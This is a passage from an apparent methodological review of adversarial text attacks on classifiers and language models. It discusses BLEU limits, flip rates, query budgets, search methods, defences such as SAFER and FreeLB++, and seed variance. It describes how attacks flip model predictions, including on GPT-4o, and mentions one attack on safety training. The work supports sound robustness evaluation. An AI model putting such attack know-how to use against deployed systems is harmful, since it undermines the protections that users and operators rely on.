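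They report that 90% of the pairs rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78 out of 100. A minimum of 78 would therefore keep most of the good edits, but this figure doesn't show how many bad edits it would let through. The example with "not" suggests that there could be quite a few. The rating scale also mixes meaning with fluency at both ends, so none of these correlations is purely about meaning.

### Comparing attacks at the same flip rate

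Average BLEU, like average edit size, can improve when an attack abandons the hard texts, so edit quality can be compared fairly only between attacks with similar flip rates.

In *Elephant in the Room* (2020), Xu, Zhong and colleagues compared six attacks on sentiment classifiers, including HotFlip, TextFooler and TYC, a gradient-based attack from 2019. They tuned the attacks to three levels of classifier accuracy after the attack and compared the edited texts at each level on BLEU, similarity of meaning and acceptability. They then ran a study with human judges.

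BLEU was computed only on texts that the attack had flipped. A failed attack may return a text that is almost unedited, with a BLEU near 1, so including such texts would raise the scores of attacks that fail often. But excluding them means that each attack is scored on a different set of texts. Matching the accuracy levels reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since two attacks can flip the same number of texts but different ones.

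HotFlip scored well on BLEU, but the human judges considered its edited texts poor paraphrases of the originals. This can happen because the BLEU formula gives 0.93 when one word in the middle of a 36-word review is replaced, whatever the new word is.

TextFooler was the most consistent attack across data sets and classifiers when BLEU, meaning and acceptability were considered together. All six attacks scored lower on these measures as they became stronger. *Elephant in the Room* also found that HotFlip and TextFooler scored higher on all three measures for longer reviews. At least part of the BLEU gain occurs because the same number of edits lowers the score less in a longer text.

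In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021), Xu, Zhong and colleagues, the same four researchers, repeated the comparison with their own attack, a network that learns to rewrite reviews. They again tuned every attack to three accuracy levels. The table shows their results for an LSTM whose accuracy fell from 96.8% to between 70% and 80% under attack. "Meaning" is the similarity between sentence vectors from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Higher is better in the last three columns.

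| Attack | Accuracy after attack | BLEU | Meaning | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 73.6% | 88.5 | 84.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewriting network | 77.1% | 83.5 | 74.6 | −5.6 |
| HotFlip | 75.3% | 80.0 | 38.1 | −7.8 |
| TYC | 75.3% | 41.2 | −7.6 | −20.7 |

HotFlip trails the rewriting network by 3.5 points on BLEU but by 36.5 points on meaning. Against a convolutional network at the weakest attack level, HotFlip scored slightly higher than TextFooler on BLEU (92.5 against 91.9), while TextFooler scored higher on meaning (94.2 against 77.1) and acceptability.

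In one published example, a reviewer called a company "unresonable and hard to deal with" and told readers to avoid it. HotFlip replaced "hard" with "ginko", while TextFooler replaced "hard" with "tough" and "avoid" with "avoids". TextFooler's version is the better paraphrase, but its complete text has a BLEU of 0.69, compared with 0.86 for HotFlip's, if punctuation marks count as words.

Xu and colleagues then showed crowdworkers 50 successful edits from each of the three best attacks at each of two accuracy levels. TextFooler's edits were the most natural and the most similar to the originals, and HotFlip's results were the weakest overall. The researchers concluded that the sentence vectors and the acceptability score had captured similarity and readability properly, but they didn't make that claim for BLEU.

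In an earlier step of the same work, two annotators judged whether a small sample of reviews edited by several versions of the rewriting network still had the original sentiment. One version had a BLEU of 80.3 and kept the sentiment in 46% of cases. With different word vectors, chosen to keep words with opposite meanings apart, BLEU was almost the same, at 79.9, but the share rose to 64%.

The matching was only approximate, because each level covers a range of ten percentage points. At the first level, HotFlip reduced the LSTM's accuracy to 80.3%, and the rewriting network reduced it to 87.7%. These are flip rates of roughly 17% and 9%, so HotFlip's task was harder. Xu and colleagues chose low flip rates so that annotators could understand the texts. The ranking could be different for attacks that flip 90% of predictions.

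*LBA* uses a simpler rule for the same purpose. It excludes an attack from the text quality comparison if its success rate is more than 20% below the others. This removes the worst cases, but an attack that is 15% behind can still benefit from skipping the hard texts.

### BLEU beside the share of changed words

If BLEU mostly reflects how much of a text has changed, it shouldn't add much to a direct count of the changes. *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search* (Pope and Fern, 2021) reports BLEU and the average share of tokens changed, along with the failure rate (the share of texts whose prediction didn't change) and perplexity under GPT-2. It compares its method, CLOSS, which explains a classifier's prediction by finding small edits that change it, with attacks that may change at most 15% of the tokens.

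Across the ten methods in Pope and Fern's results for RoBERTa on short IMDB reviews, BLEU has a correlation of −0.86 with the share of tokens changed but only −0.28 with perplexity, calculated from the published averages. Pope and Fern noticed the first relationship themselves and dropped BLEU from their later experiments because of it. In one of those experiments, they switched off a step of CLOSS. The share of tokens changed hardly moved (3.13% to 3.25%), but perplexity fell from 72.4 to 63.3, a gain in fluency that BLEU would probably not have reflected.

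They also asked eight people to rank edits of the same 100 reviews by grammar. These are the figures for BERT, the classifier in that test, with the scores from the larger experiment:

| Method | BLEU | Perplexity | Average rank for grammar (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 0.93 | 98.9 | 1.54 |
| BERT-Attack, without meaning constraints | 0.88 | 120 | 1.68 |
| HotFlip, tuned version | 0.90 | 129 | 2.50 |

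Ranking the three methods by perplexity gives the same order as the human judgments. Ranking them by BLEU puts HotFlip ahead of BERT-Attack, although HotFlip's grammar was clearly worse. Three methods are too few to prove much, but this disagreement is expected from how BLEU is calculated.

Perplexity also has problems. Pope and Fern got higher perplexity for edits made against BERT than for edits made against RoBERTa, and they attribute the difference to capitalization. Their BERT model uses only lowercase text, while GPT-2 distinguishes case, so GPT-2 assigns the BERT edits higher perplexity for reasons unrelated to the attack.

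Another result shows how little BLEU has to do with meaning. Removing TextFooler's constraints on meaning and grammar lowered its failure rate against RoBERTa from 22.3% to 12.7%, as expected. But its BLEU rose from 0.82 to 0.85, because with a free choice of replacements the attack could flip the prediction by changing fewer words.

### Flip rate at a minimum BLEU

An evaluator who does use BLEU as a limit can draw the same kind of curve as for an edit budget. Let $s_i$ be the highest BLEU of any edit with which the attack flipped text $i$, and leave it undefined if the attack failed. The flip rate at a minimum BLEU of $s$ is

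$$G(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{the attack flipped text } i \text{ and } s_i \ge s].$$

The curve falls as the minimum BLEU score rises. Without smoothing, any edit that leaves no four consecutive original words intact scores 0, so the curve can't distinguish replacing two words with synonyms in a short sentence from rewriting the sentence completely.

The same minimum BLEU score also allows different amounts of change in texts of different lengths. At 0.80, an attack on the ten-word sentence about the film can replace only the first word or the last word. In a text of 100 different words, it can replace seven words that are far apart, or more if they are close together. A data set with longer texts will therefore tend to have a higher flip rate at the same minimum. Fluency limits can have this problem too. *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers*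 (2024) measured success rates at two fluency thresholds. The rates were higher at the looser threshold, and two older attacks did worse on German. The paper attributes the German result partly to shorter documents, in which each replaced token affects the fluency score more.

As with an edit budget, filtering the finished texts can give a lower flip rate than applying the minimum BLEU during the search. Suppose two edits would each flip the decision on the sentence about the film. Replacing "certainly" with "definitely" gives a BLEU of 0.66. Changing "Overall this" to "Altogether that" gives 0.76, despite changing two words, because they are at the edge of the sentence. An attack that starts with the most influential word replaces "certainly", flips the decision and stops. If the evaluator then discards texts that score below 0.70, this one counts as a failure. A search that checks BLEU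 before accepting each edit would reject "definitely", continue, and could find the other flip.

The gap between the two flip rates may be especially large with BLEU, since most attacks choose words by their influence on the decision and ignore their position. But searching within the limit isn't always better, because it can miss edits that are reachable only by exceeding the limit and then returning within it. The attack of Liu and colleagues searches in this second way.

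*R&R* (2021) supports the general point, arguing that existing attacks produce text with poor fluency and similarity because they choose each edit for its effect on the classifier. Its own attack scores candidates on fluency, similarity and misclassification together, and it can make an edit that improves the text even if the edit doesn't yet help flip the prediction. Its success rates were 16.2%, 12.8% and 14.0% higher than those of the best earlier attacks on three types of classifier. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching rather than filtering, because the new attack also produces its edits differently.

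A threshold inside an attack can also change which texts the attack produces. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes an attack in which one language model writes the edited texts and another scores their similarity to the original. On two data sets, GPT-4o's success rate was slightly higher with a similarity threshold of 7 than with 5. Filtering a fixed set of texts more strictly can only remove successes, so either the stricter threshold led to different texts or the difference was chance.

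### The case for BLEU

One advantage of BLEU as a limit is that it takes little compute, because it only counts words. *TensorBLEU* (2025) presents a version that scores each sentence separately on a graphics processor, fast enough to use while a model is training. BLEU is also reproducible, since two researchers with the same texts and settings get exactly the same number.

Limits based on neural networks are harder to define precisely. According to *SPARTA* (2025), many recent studies filter paraphrases by the similarity of their sentence vectors, with a cutoff that depends on which network produced the vectors. An attack can also fool the network that measures similarity. If the search tries thousands of edits and keeps those that the network scores above the cutoff, it will tend to keep edits that the network scores too high. *From Insight to Exploit* concludes that vector similarity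 doesn't reflect the quality of adversarial texts well.

BLEU has many flaws, but they are easy to see. An attacker can keep the score high by editing the beginning or end of a text, by putting edits next to each other, or by inserting words instead of replacing them. A limit on the word distance takes as little compute and is as reproducible, and it doesn't depend on where the edits are. It is probably the better choice for a new evaluation, with BLEU added where earlier papers used it.

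Recent attack papers seem to have moved in that direction. Liang and colleagues and *RL-ATTACK* (2026) both measure the share of changed words and the similarity of meaning. *LBA* adds perplexity, grammar errors and two ratings by GPT-4o, and *Iron Sharpens Iron* adds a reading-ease score. *Layer-Wise Perturbations via Sparse Autoencoders for Adversarial Text Generation* (2025), which attacks the safety training of language models, still reports BLEU as a measure of text quality, next to a separate score for similarity of meaning. A high BLEU score would show that the attack kept most of the original wording, while a fluent prompt in entirely new words would score near 0.

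## Controlled re-runs that change one condition at a time

Published attacks tend to differ in several parts, so a gap between their flip rates doesn't show which part caused it. In a controlled re-run, the evaluator changes one condition and runs the attack again on the same texts and victim model. If the flip rate changes by more than chance would explain, the changed condition is the cause, at least for that model and those texts.

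A dispute about TextFooler needed such a re-run. Its developers reported a higher success rate in 2019 than the genetic attack had reached in 2018, but TextFooler also allowed replacement words that were less like the originals. Its minimum cosine similarity, a score that is 1 when two word vectors point in the same direction, was 0.5, while the genetic attack's was 0.75. The higher success rate could therefore have come from a better search or from the looser limit.

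### Setting the limits by asking people

Morris and colleagues first checked whether edits by TextFooler and the genetic attack preserved meaning. For each combination of attack and data set, crowdworkers rated 100 successful edits, with ten ratings per edit. They saw the original and edited texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the minimum average of 4 ("agree") that the researchers had proposed.

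The wording of the statement matters. Earlier studies often asked how "similar" the two texts were, but people tend to call texts similar if they share most of their words, even when the meaning differs.

To find better thresholds, Morris and colleagues showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing the first with the second generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. They used the answers to set a minimum word similarity of 0.9. With that limit in place, they ran the attack at five sentence-similarity thresholds, from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ratings for 100 edits at each. They chose 0.98, where the raters agreed on average that the meaning was the same.

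They also added a grammar checker, LanguageTool, and rejected any edit that introduced an error. At the original settings, LanguageTool had found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's edits and 32% of the genetic attack's. One such error, "a" before a plural (as in "a grates, lanky flick"), occurred 20 times in the original texts and 294 times in the edited ones.

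The stricter attack, TFAdjusted, uses the same search as TextFooler. The table compares the two attacks on BERT. In the SNLI and MNLI data sets, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another.

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Flip rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
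| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |

The flip rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every data set. The edits also became harder to spot. On MR, people shown a mix of original and edited sentences identified 69.2% correctly with TextFooler's edits and 58.8% with TFAdjusted's; guessing would give 50%. On Yelp, the meaning rating is still slightly below the target of 4.

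The search method stayed the same, so the fall comes from the constraints. But Morris and colleagues changed the two thresholds and the grammar check together, and also replaced the network that computes sentence similarity. The limit of 0.98 is therefore not on the same scale as TextFooler's own sentence limit.

The low flip rates also don't prove that BERT resists nearly all edits that keep the meaning. The ratings show that people generally accept the edits that pass the new limits, but not how many acceptable edits the limits reject. Of the ten random attempts on MR that the paper prints, TextFooler flipped nine and TFAdjusted flipped one. In one of the eight lost flips, changing "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" clearly alters the verdict on the film. But another changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would probably accept.

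### Removing one constraint

To separate the effects, Morris and colleagues removed each constraint from TFAdjusted in turn and kept the other two.

| Constraint removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
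| Grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |

Removing the word limit has by far the largest effect. On Yelp, it raises the flip rate from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing the grammar check adds only half a percentage point. On IMDB, the flip rate without the word limit is higher than TextFooler's 85.0%, which is possible because TextFooler still had a word limit of 0.5.

The strict sentence limit therefore stops few flips on IMDB when nothing restricts the individual words. IMDB reviews are long, so replacing a few words probably changes the sentence vector very little. On MR, where texts average about 20 words, the sentence limit keeps the flip rate to 52.9%. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because MNLI texts are also short and their flip rate is 82.7%.

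The constraints' effects overlap, so these figures don't give each constraint's share of the total effect. On IMDB, removing the word limit raises the flip rate by 73 points and removing the sentence limit raises it by 31, but all the constraints together lowered it by only 71. Many edits violate both limits and stay blocked when only one is removed. Overlap could also explain why the grammar check seems to matter so little, since an ungrammatical replacement is often a poor synonym too, and the word limit may already have rejected it. Adding only the grammar check to the original TextFooler would isolate its effect, but the paper doesn't report that run.

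### The same constraints with a different search

Morris and colleagues compared TextFooler's search with the genetic search on 1,000 MR texts, with BERT as the victim model. They ran both searches under TextFooler's constraints and then under TFAdjusted's.

| Constraints | Search | Flip rate | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler's | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77.0 |
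| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,225.7 |
| TFAdjusted's | TextFooler's | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27.1 |
| TFAdjusted's | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,431.6 |

The genetic search outperforms TextFooler under both sets of constraints, which reverses the published ranking. TextFooler had appeared better because its constraints were looser. But the genetic search needs 42 times as many queries as TextFooler under the loose constraints and 164 times as many under the strict ones.

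The lead under the strict constraints is weak evidence, because 1.4 percentage points are at most 14 texts and the genetic search makes random choices. The lead of 3.9 points under the loose constraints is more convincing, but there is a problem with the baseline. In this comparison, TextFooler with its own constraints flips 91.1% on MR, while the paper's earlier results give 86.6% for what appears to be the same attack, model and data set. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is larger than the gap between the two searches. If both searches ran under the same settings, the comparison between them is still valid, but a reader who took one figure from each table could get the wrong size for the gap. (The paper's tables also disagree about TFAdjusted on MNLI, at 14.8% and 14.3%.)

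Yoo and colleagues ran a broader comparison of searches on BERT and an LSTM, using three data sets and three search spaces. The genetic search beat a search that ranks words by deletion, as TextFooler does, in 14 of the 15 combinations they report. The exception was BERT on Yelp in the largest search space, where the ranking method had a flip rate of 91.9% and the genetic search 89.3%. So the corrected order of the two searches mostly holds up.

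### Search space against search method

Yoo and colleagues built their search spaces from three sources of replacement words:

- nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors, with a minimum word similarity of 0.9 and a minimum BERTScore of 0.9 (BERTScore compares two texts using BERT's vectors for their words);
- HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into basic units, with the same minimum BERTScore but no word limit;
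- WordNet, a database of synonyms and other word relations, with a minimum similarity of 0.9 between sentence vectors.

In all three, a replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the attack could change each word only once. The original genetic and particle swarm searches combine texts without checking whether the result meets the constraints, so they could leave the search space. Yoo and colleagues added that check to keep the spaces equal.

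These are their flip rates for BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews. Greedy search here tries every permitted replacement at every position, keeps the best one, and repeats. Beam search does the same but keeps the best eight texts at each step.

| Search | Word vectors | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Words ranked by deletion | 33.7% | 91.9% | 54.3% |
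| Greedy | 39.5% | 93.2% | 63.2% |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% | 95.6% | 67.3% |
| Genetic | 37.6% | 89.3% | 62.1% |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 96.6% | 74.9% |

The same greedy search flips 39.5%, 93.2% or 63.2% of the texts, depending on the search space. Within any one space, the best and worst searches in the table differ by at most 24 points. Changing words in random order, which the researchers included only as a baseline, flips more texts with HowNet than particle swarm search does with word vectors, so someone comparing the two could claim a 25-point gain without having improved the search.

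Each space combines a source of words with its own constraints, so these runs don't separate the effect of the source from that of the constraints. The word limit had a large effect in the TFAdjusted experiment, which suggests that the HowNet figures are high partly because they were obtained without that limit.

Differences between good searches are much smaller. On average over the 15 combinations, particle swarm search had a flip rate 1.2 percentage points higher than beam search and used 6.3 times as many queries. The query ratio is 10.8 if it includes one outlier, BERT on SNLI with word vectors, where particle swarm search used 1,248 queries and beam search 18 for the same flip rate of 20.1%. Nearly three-quarters of the gain in flip rate comes from the three runs with BERT on Yelp, and on SNLI particle swarm search never did better than beam search.

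Yoo and colleagues compared edit quality only on texts that every search had flipped, which avoids the bias from averaging each search over a different set of successes. With WordNet replacements on Yelp, beam search changed 4.5% of the words in these texts and raised perplexity by 46%. Particle swarm search, which had the highest flip rate, changed 9.7% and raised perplexity by 111%.

The common set contains only texts that every search flipped, so it can't be larger than the number the weakest search flipped. For BERT on MR with word vectors, ranking by deletion flipped 17.0% of at most 500 texts, which limits the comparison to 85 texts at most. The comparison doesn't show which search makes better edits on harder texts.

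### Changing the query budget

The query budget can also change the ranking of attacks. Suppose a text has 100 words with five permitted replacements each, and three replacements are enough to flip the decision. Greedy search tries all 500 single replacements in the first step, 495 in the second and up to 490 in the third, so it may need nearly 1,500 queries. Ranking words by deletion takes 100 queries, plus five for each word then replaced, so the whole attack needs 115 if the three top-ranked words are the right ones. With a budget of 300, greedy search runs out of queries during its first step.

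Yoo and colleagues varied the query budget, up to 20,000 queries on Yelp and 3,000 on the other two data sets. On Yelp and MR, ranking methods led at small budgets, and greedy and beam search overtook them at larger budgets. At the smallest budgets, even replacing words in random order did better than ranking by deletion.

More recent work starts from small budgets. *LBA*, a 2026 paper on a hard-label attack of the same name, bases its budgets for each data set on the average number of queries TextFooler needs. For MR, TextFooler averages 110 queries, and the "tiny", "tight" and "moderate" budgets are 50, 100 and 150. For IMDB, they are 400, 700 and 1,000. The table gives results for 500 MR texts with BERT as the victim model. TextBugger, like TextFooler, uses the victim model's scores, and HQA-Attack is a hard-label attack from 2024.

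| Query budget | Flip rate, TextFooler | Flip rate, TextBugger | Flip rate, hard-label attacks | Words changed, HQA-Attack | Words changed, LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.7% | 32.6% | 90.7% | 25.2% | 14.0% |
| 100 | 51.9% | 58.9% | 93.6% | 16.2% | 12.4% |
| 150 | 73.2% | 63.3% | 94.6% | 14.4% | 12.1% |

TextFooler is well behind TextBugger at 50 queries but ten points ahead at 150. Testing only at 50 queries would therefore give the opposite ranking from testing only at 150.

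The hard-label attacks flip far more texts than TextFooler at 50 queries, although they use only the model's predicted labels. All five in the comparison begin by replacing words with random synonyms until the decision flips, so they share one flip rate. They then use the remaining queries to make the edit smaller or more natural. With more queries, TextFooler flips more texts, while the hard-label attacks mostly improve their edits. Equal query budgets alone therefore don't make the flip rates comparable, because the edits differ so much in size.

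LBA's advantage also depends on the query budget. At 50 queries, the share of words it changes is 11 percentage points lower than HQA-Attack's, but at 150 the gap is only 2.4 points, and semantic similarity is practically equal (0.8741 against 0.8735). In contrast, Liang and colleagues found that the lead of their attack, PivotAttack, over the others grew with the budget when they tested six budgets from 50 to 500 queries on MR, with a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 as the victim model.

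At 50 queries, TextFooler changed 11.4% of the words, fewer than LBA, but flipped only 13.7% of the texts. *LBA* leaves attacks with much lower success rates out of the quality comparison because of cases like this. But the 20% cutoff can separate attacks that are nearly equal. On IMDB with 700 queries, the hard-label attacks flip 88.8%, TextBugger 69.8% and TextFooler 66.0%. If the cutoff is in percentage points, TextBugger stays in the comparison at 19.0 points behind the hard-label attacks, and TextFooler drops out at 22.8.

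The same paper also includes a re-run that may have changed the query budget along with the attack's components. It tests LBA on MR without some of its components, using a budget of 100 queries according to the text. But the figures for the complete attack, including 14.03% of words changed, are exactly those from the main results for 50 queries. Either the whole test used 50 queries, or the complete attack had half the budget of the reduced versions. In the second case, the components help more than the comparison suggests.

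Query counts also don't measure all the computation an attack needs. Liu and colleagues found that loosening the provisional limit in their attack increased both its success rate and its running time. The query count doesn't include this extra time because the attack prepares its edited texts on other classifiers.

### When a small budget makes a model look robust

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested how the size of the attack's search affects conclusions about a defence. Their victim models give each text a score instead of a label. An attack on a search engine's retriever, for example, succeeds if an irrelevant passage ranks first after the edits.

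Their large budget allowed 512 steps of beam search with 256 candidates per step, or up to 131,072 scored texts. The small budget allowed 128 steps with 64 candidates per step, or up to 8,192 texts. They attacked an ordinary retriever and one trained to resist simple character and word edits. The training seemed to reduce the attack's success rate much more under the small budget than under the large one, which they describe as a false sense of robustness.

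In Tamber and colleagues' main results, the attack with the large budget succeeded on 99.7% of passages for the ordinary retriever and on 94.8% for one trained at medium strength. The average number of steps, with failures counted as 512, rose from 63 to 161. Successful attacks alone took about 61 and 142 steps. A limit of 128 steps would therefore stop many attacks on the trained retriever that would have succeeded with more steps, but relatively few on the ordinary one. Tamber and colleagues report the number of steps next to the success rate because it still differs between two models when the attack eventually succeeds on almost every text for both.

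In this test, however, a longer search also makes a larger edit, because every step changes the text. In one of the paper's examples, a passage about trees ranks first for a question about caffeine after 407 edits, but its second half is gibberish. A spammer whose message must stay readable couldn't use that edit. Separating the effect of search length from that of edit size would require varying the number of candidates while keeping the number of steps fixed.

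### Shared limits for comparing defences

The comparisons so far mostly use one victim model and change the attack. Comparing defences requires changing the defence and keeping the attack fixed. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this for eleven defences built on BERT, including their own, FreeLB++. Earlier papers on defences had used different synonym lists, query budgets and limits on changed words.

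They set four limits for every attack:

- a similarity of at least 0.84 between sentence vectors;
- at most 50 synonyms per word;
- changes to at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB;
- a maximum number of queries equal to 50 times the length of the text.

The researchers chose the second and third limits by varying one at a time. With more than 50 synonyms, for example, BERT's accuracy under attack hardly fell any further. The two percentages differ because IMDB reviews are longer than AG News items. On average, 30% of an AG News item is about 13 words, while 10% of an IMDB review is about 21. The query limit for an AG News item of average length is 2,200, but TextFooler used an average of 317 against undefended BERT, so the limit rarely constrained it. The limit mainly hurt the genetic and particle swarm searches, which did poorly in preliminary tests and were left out.

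With the limits fixed, the best defence still depends on the attack. On AG News, FreeLB++ kept 51.5% accuracy under TextFooler, 13 points more than any other defence. Under BERT-Attack, it kept 41.8%, and six other defences did better. On IMDB, it had the highest accuracy under all three attacks tested.

Li and colleagues ran two tests that each changed one condition of the defence. The first involved defences that classify many randomly altered copies of a text and either average the scores or take a majority vote. The second gave the defence the attacker's synonym list during training, as some earlier papers had done. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler on AG News, where undefended BERT's accuracy is 19.1%.

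| Defence | Condition changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER (random synonyms) | Averaged scores to majority vote | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK (hides 5% of words) | Averaged scores to majority vote | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK (hides 90% of words) | Averaged scores to majority vote | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| SAFER | Separate to shared synonym list | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| DNE (trains on mixtures of synonyms) | Separate to shared synonym list | 28.7% | 44.9% |
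| ASCC (trains on mixtures of synonyms) | Separate to shared synonym list | 28.2% | 39.0% |

The vote raises SAFER's accuracy by 47 points, but this doesn't mean that far fewer of the possible edits could flip its decisions. When almost all copies vote the same way, most edits leave the vote unchanged, so TextFooler, which looks for small drops in a score, discards words that might have helped. Li and colleagues therefore recommend averaged scores for testing new defences. A hard-label attack would also be a useful test because it doesn't need a score that changes gradually. Whether voting makes a deployed system safer depends on whether attackers have such a method.

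The synonym test shows that part of the robustness in earlier papers came from defenders knowing which words the attack would use. Even the "separate" lists overlap, with about 70% of the words in the defender's list also appearing in the attacker's. For those words, the attacker's list includes 73% of the defender's synonyms. Accuracy against completely unfamiliar replacements could therefore be even lower.

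### Other thresholds and newer victim models

Thresholds from one experiment don't automatically carry over to another. Yoo and colleagues set all their similarity limits to 0.9 because Morris and colleagues had found that high values preserve meaning better. But the human ratings supported 0.9 for the similarity of two word vectors, not for BERTScore or sentence vectors. With BERTScore at 0.9 and HowNet replacements, greedy search flips 93.2% on Yelp, while TFAdjusted flips 5.3%. The benchmark by Li and colleagues takes its sentence limit of 0.84 from the original TextFooler settings, whose edits the crowdworkers had rated well below "agree".

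Most of these re-runs also use BERT or an LSTM as the victim model. *LBA* includes some language models, tested with the tiny budgets, and gives one flip rate for all the hard-label attacks on each model:

| Victim model | MR | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7% | 97.1% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 89.6% | 63.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 96.6% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 50.7% |

The attacks flip more Yelp reviews than MR sentences when the victim is BERT, but for the three language models the flip rate is 21 to 27 points higher on MR. (The version name in the paper, GPT-4o-mini-tts, belongs to a speech model, so it isn't clear which model produced the last row.) If changing the victim model can reverse the order of two data sets, it could also change how much a constraint or a larger budget matters. The fall from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp is therefore a result about BERT, and the experiment would have to be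 repeated on a language model to show whether a similar fall occurs there.

The similarity limits depend less on the victim model, because they are based on what readers accept. But the raters for the sentence limit saw only word replacements that had flipped BERT's prediction. When an attack uses a language model to rewrite whole sentences, there may be no pairs of swapped words to compare. In that case the word limit, which had the largest effect in these experiments, can't be applied.

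## How much results change from seed to seed

Some attacks in the controlled re-runs had flip rates only one or two percentage points apart, and some of those attacks make random choices. To judge such a small difference, the evaluator has to know how much the flip rate changes when only the seed changes.

### Five sources of variation

| Source | What differs | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Texts drawn | Another sample would contain easier or harder texts | Resample the texts |
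| The attack's random choices | Which words and replacements the attack tries | Repeat the attack with a new seed |
| Training of a learned attacker | The attacker itself | Train the attacker again |
| Training of the victim model | Which texts it gets right and how close they are to flipping | Train the victim model again and repeat the attack |
| Sampled output | The label a language model gives to the same text | Classify the same text several times |

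A new seed doesn't change the results of an attack that makes no random choices. TextFooler, as described in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025), has no random steps, so five runs on the same texts and victim model give the same result. Greedy and beam search are also deterministic unless the transformation is random.

Genetic attacks depend heavily on chance. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) describe one that randomly chooses which word to replace, so that the search doesn't get stuck. It also randomly chooses which edited texts to combine, favouring the more successful ones, and copies each of their replacements with a probability of 50%.

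Singh and colleagues give one accuracy for each victim model and data set, and don't report the number of runs or the spread. On MR, their attack lowered BERT's accuracy to 19.5%, compared with 36.5% for BAE, an older attack. On AG News, the figures were 73.2% and 81.6%. The 17-point gap on MR would probably remain with other seeds, but it is harder to tell whether the 8-point gap on AG News would. Anyone repeating the experiment would also have to guess the population size, which is 60 edited texts in the paper's text but 20 in its table of settings.

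### The variance of a mean flip rate

Suppose an evaluator runs an attack $S$ times on the same $n$ texts, with a new seed each time, and averages the flip rates. The variance of that average is

$$\frac{V_{\text{text}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{nS} + \frac{V_{\text{run}}}{S}.$$

Each text $i$ has some probability $p_i$ of flipping in a run. $V_{\text{text}}$ is the variance of these probabilities across texts. $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is large when the same text flips in some runs and not in others. $V_{\text{run}}$ is the variance from factors that raise or lower the flip rate for a whole run, such as a badly trained attacker.

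*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the first two terms for language models that answer each question several times. The third term is needed when a seed affects all texts at once.

The table gives the standard error (the square root of the variance) in percentage points for an attack with a flip rate of about 50%, assuming $V_{\text{text}} = 0.15$, $V_{\text{within}} = 0.10$ and $n = 200$.

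| Run-level deviation ($\sqrt{V_{\text{run}}}$) | One run | Five runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 6 points | 7.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |

If the run-level deviation is zero, four extra runs hardly help, and adding texts would help more. With a deviation of 6 points, one run on a million texts would still have a standard error of 6 points, because the last term doesn't depend on $n$.

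The per-text record contains what the evaluator needs to estimate the terms. If text $i$ flipped in $f_i$ of $S$ runs, then $V_{\text{within}}$ is roughly the average of

$$\frac{f_i\,(S - f_i)}{S\,(S-1)}.$$

The variance of the flip rate across runs estimates $V_{\text{run}} + V_{\text{within}}/n$. In the example, $V_{\text{within}}/n$ alone gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so a difference of about that size between runs is not evidence that some seeds are better than others.

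### Why pooled runs give narrow intervals

At a flip rate of 50%, five runs on 200 texts give a standard error of 2.9 points without a run-level deviation and 4.0 points with a deviation of 6 points. The corresponding 95% intervals are about ±5.7 and ±7.8 points. Treating the 1,000 resulting rows as independent trials understates the standard error as 1.6 points and the interval as ±3.1 points.

The rows aren't independent because a text that flipped in the first run is likely to flip in the second. With a deterministic attack, the repeated rows add no information, but pooling five identical runs would shrink the confidence interval by more than half. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers for this reason and recommends averaging the answers to each question first, then calculating the standard error across questions.

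Related texts cause the same problem in a single run. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, was 3.05 times larger after grouping the questions by passage. An evaluator who attacks several sentences from each review should likewise treat the review as the unit of analysis.

### When the attacker is a trained model

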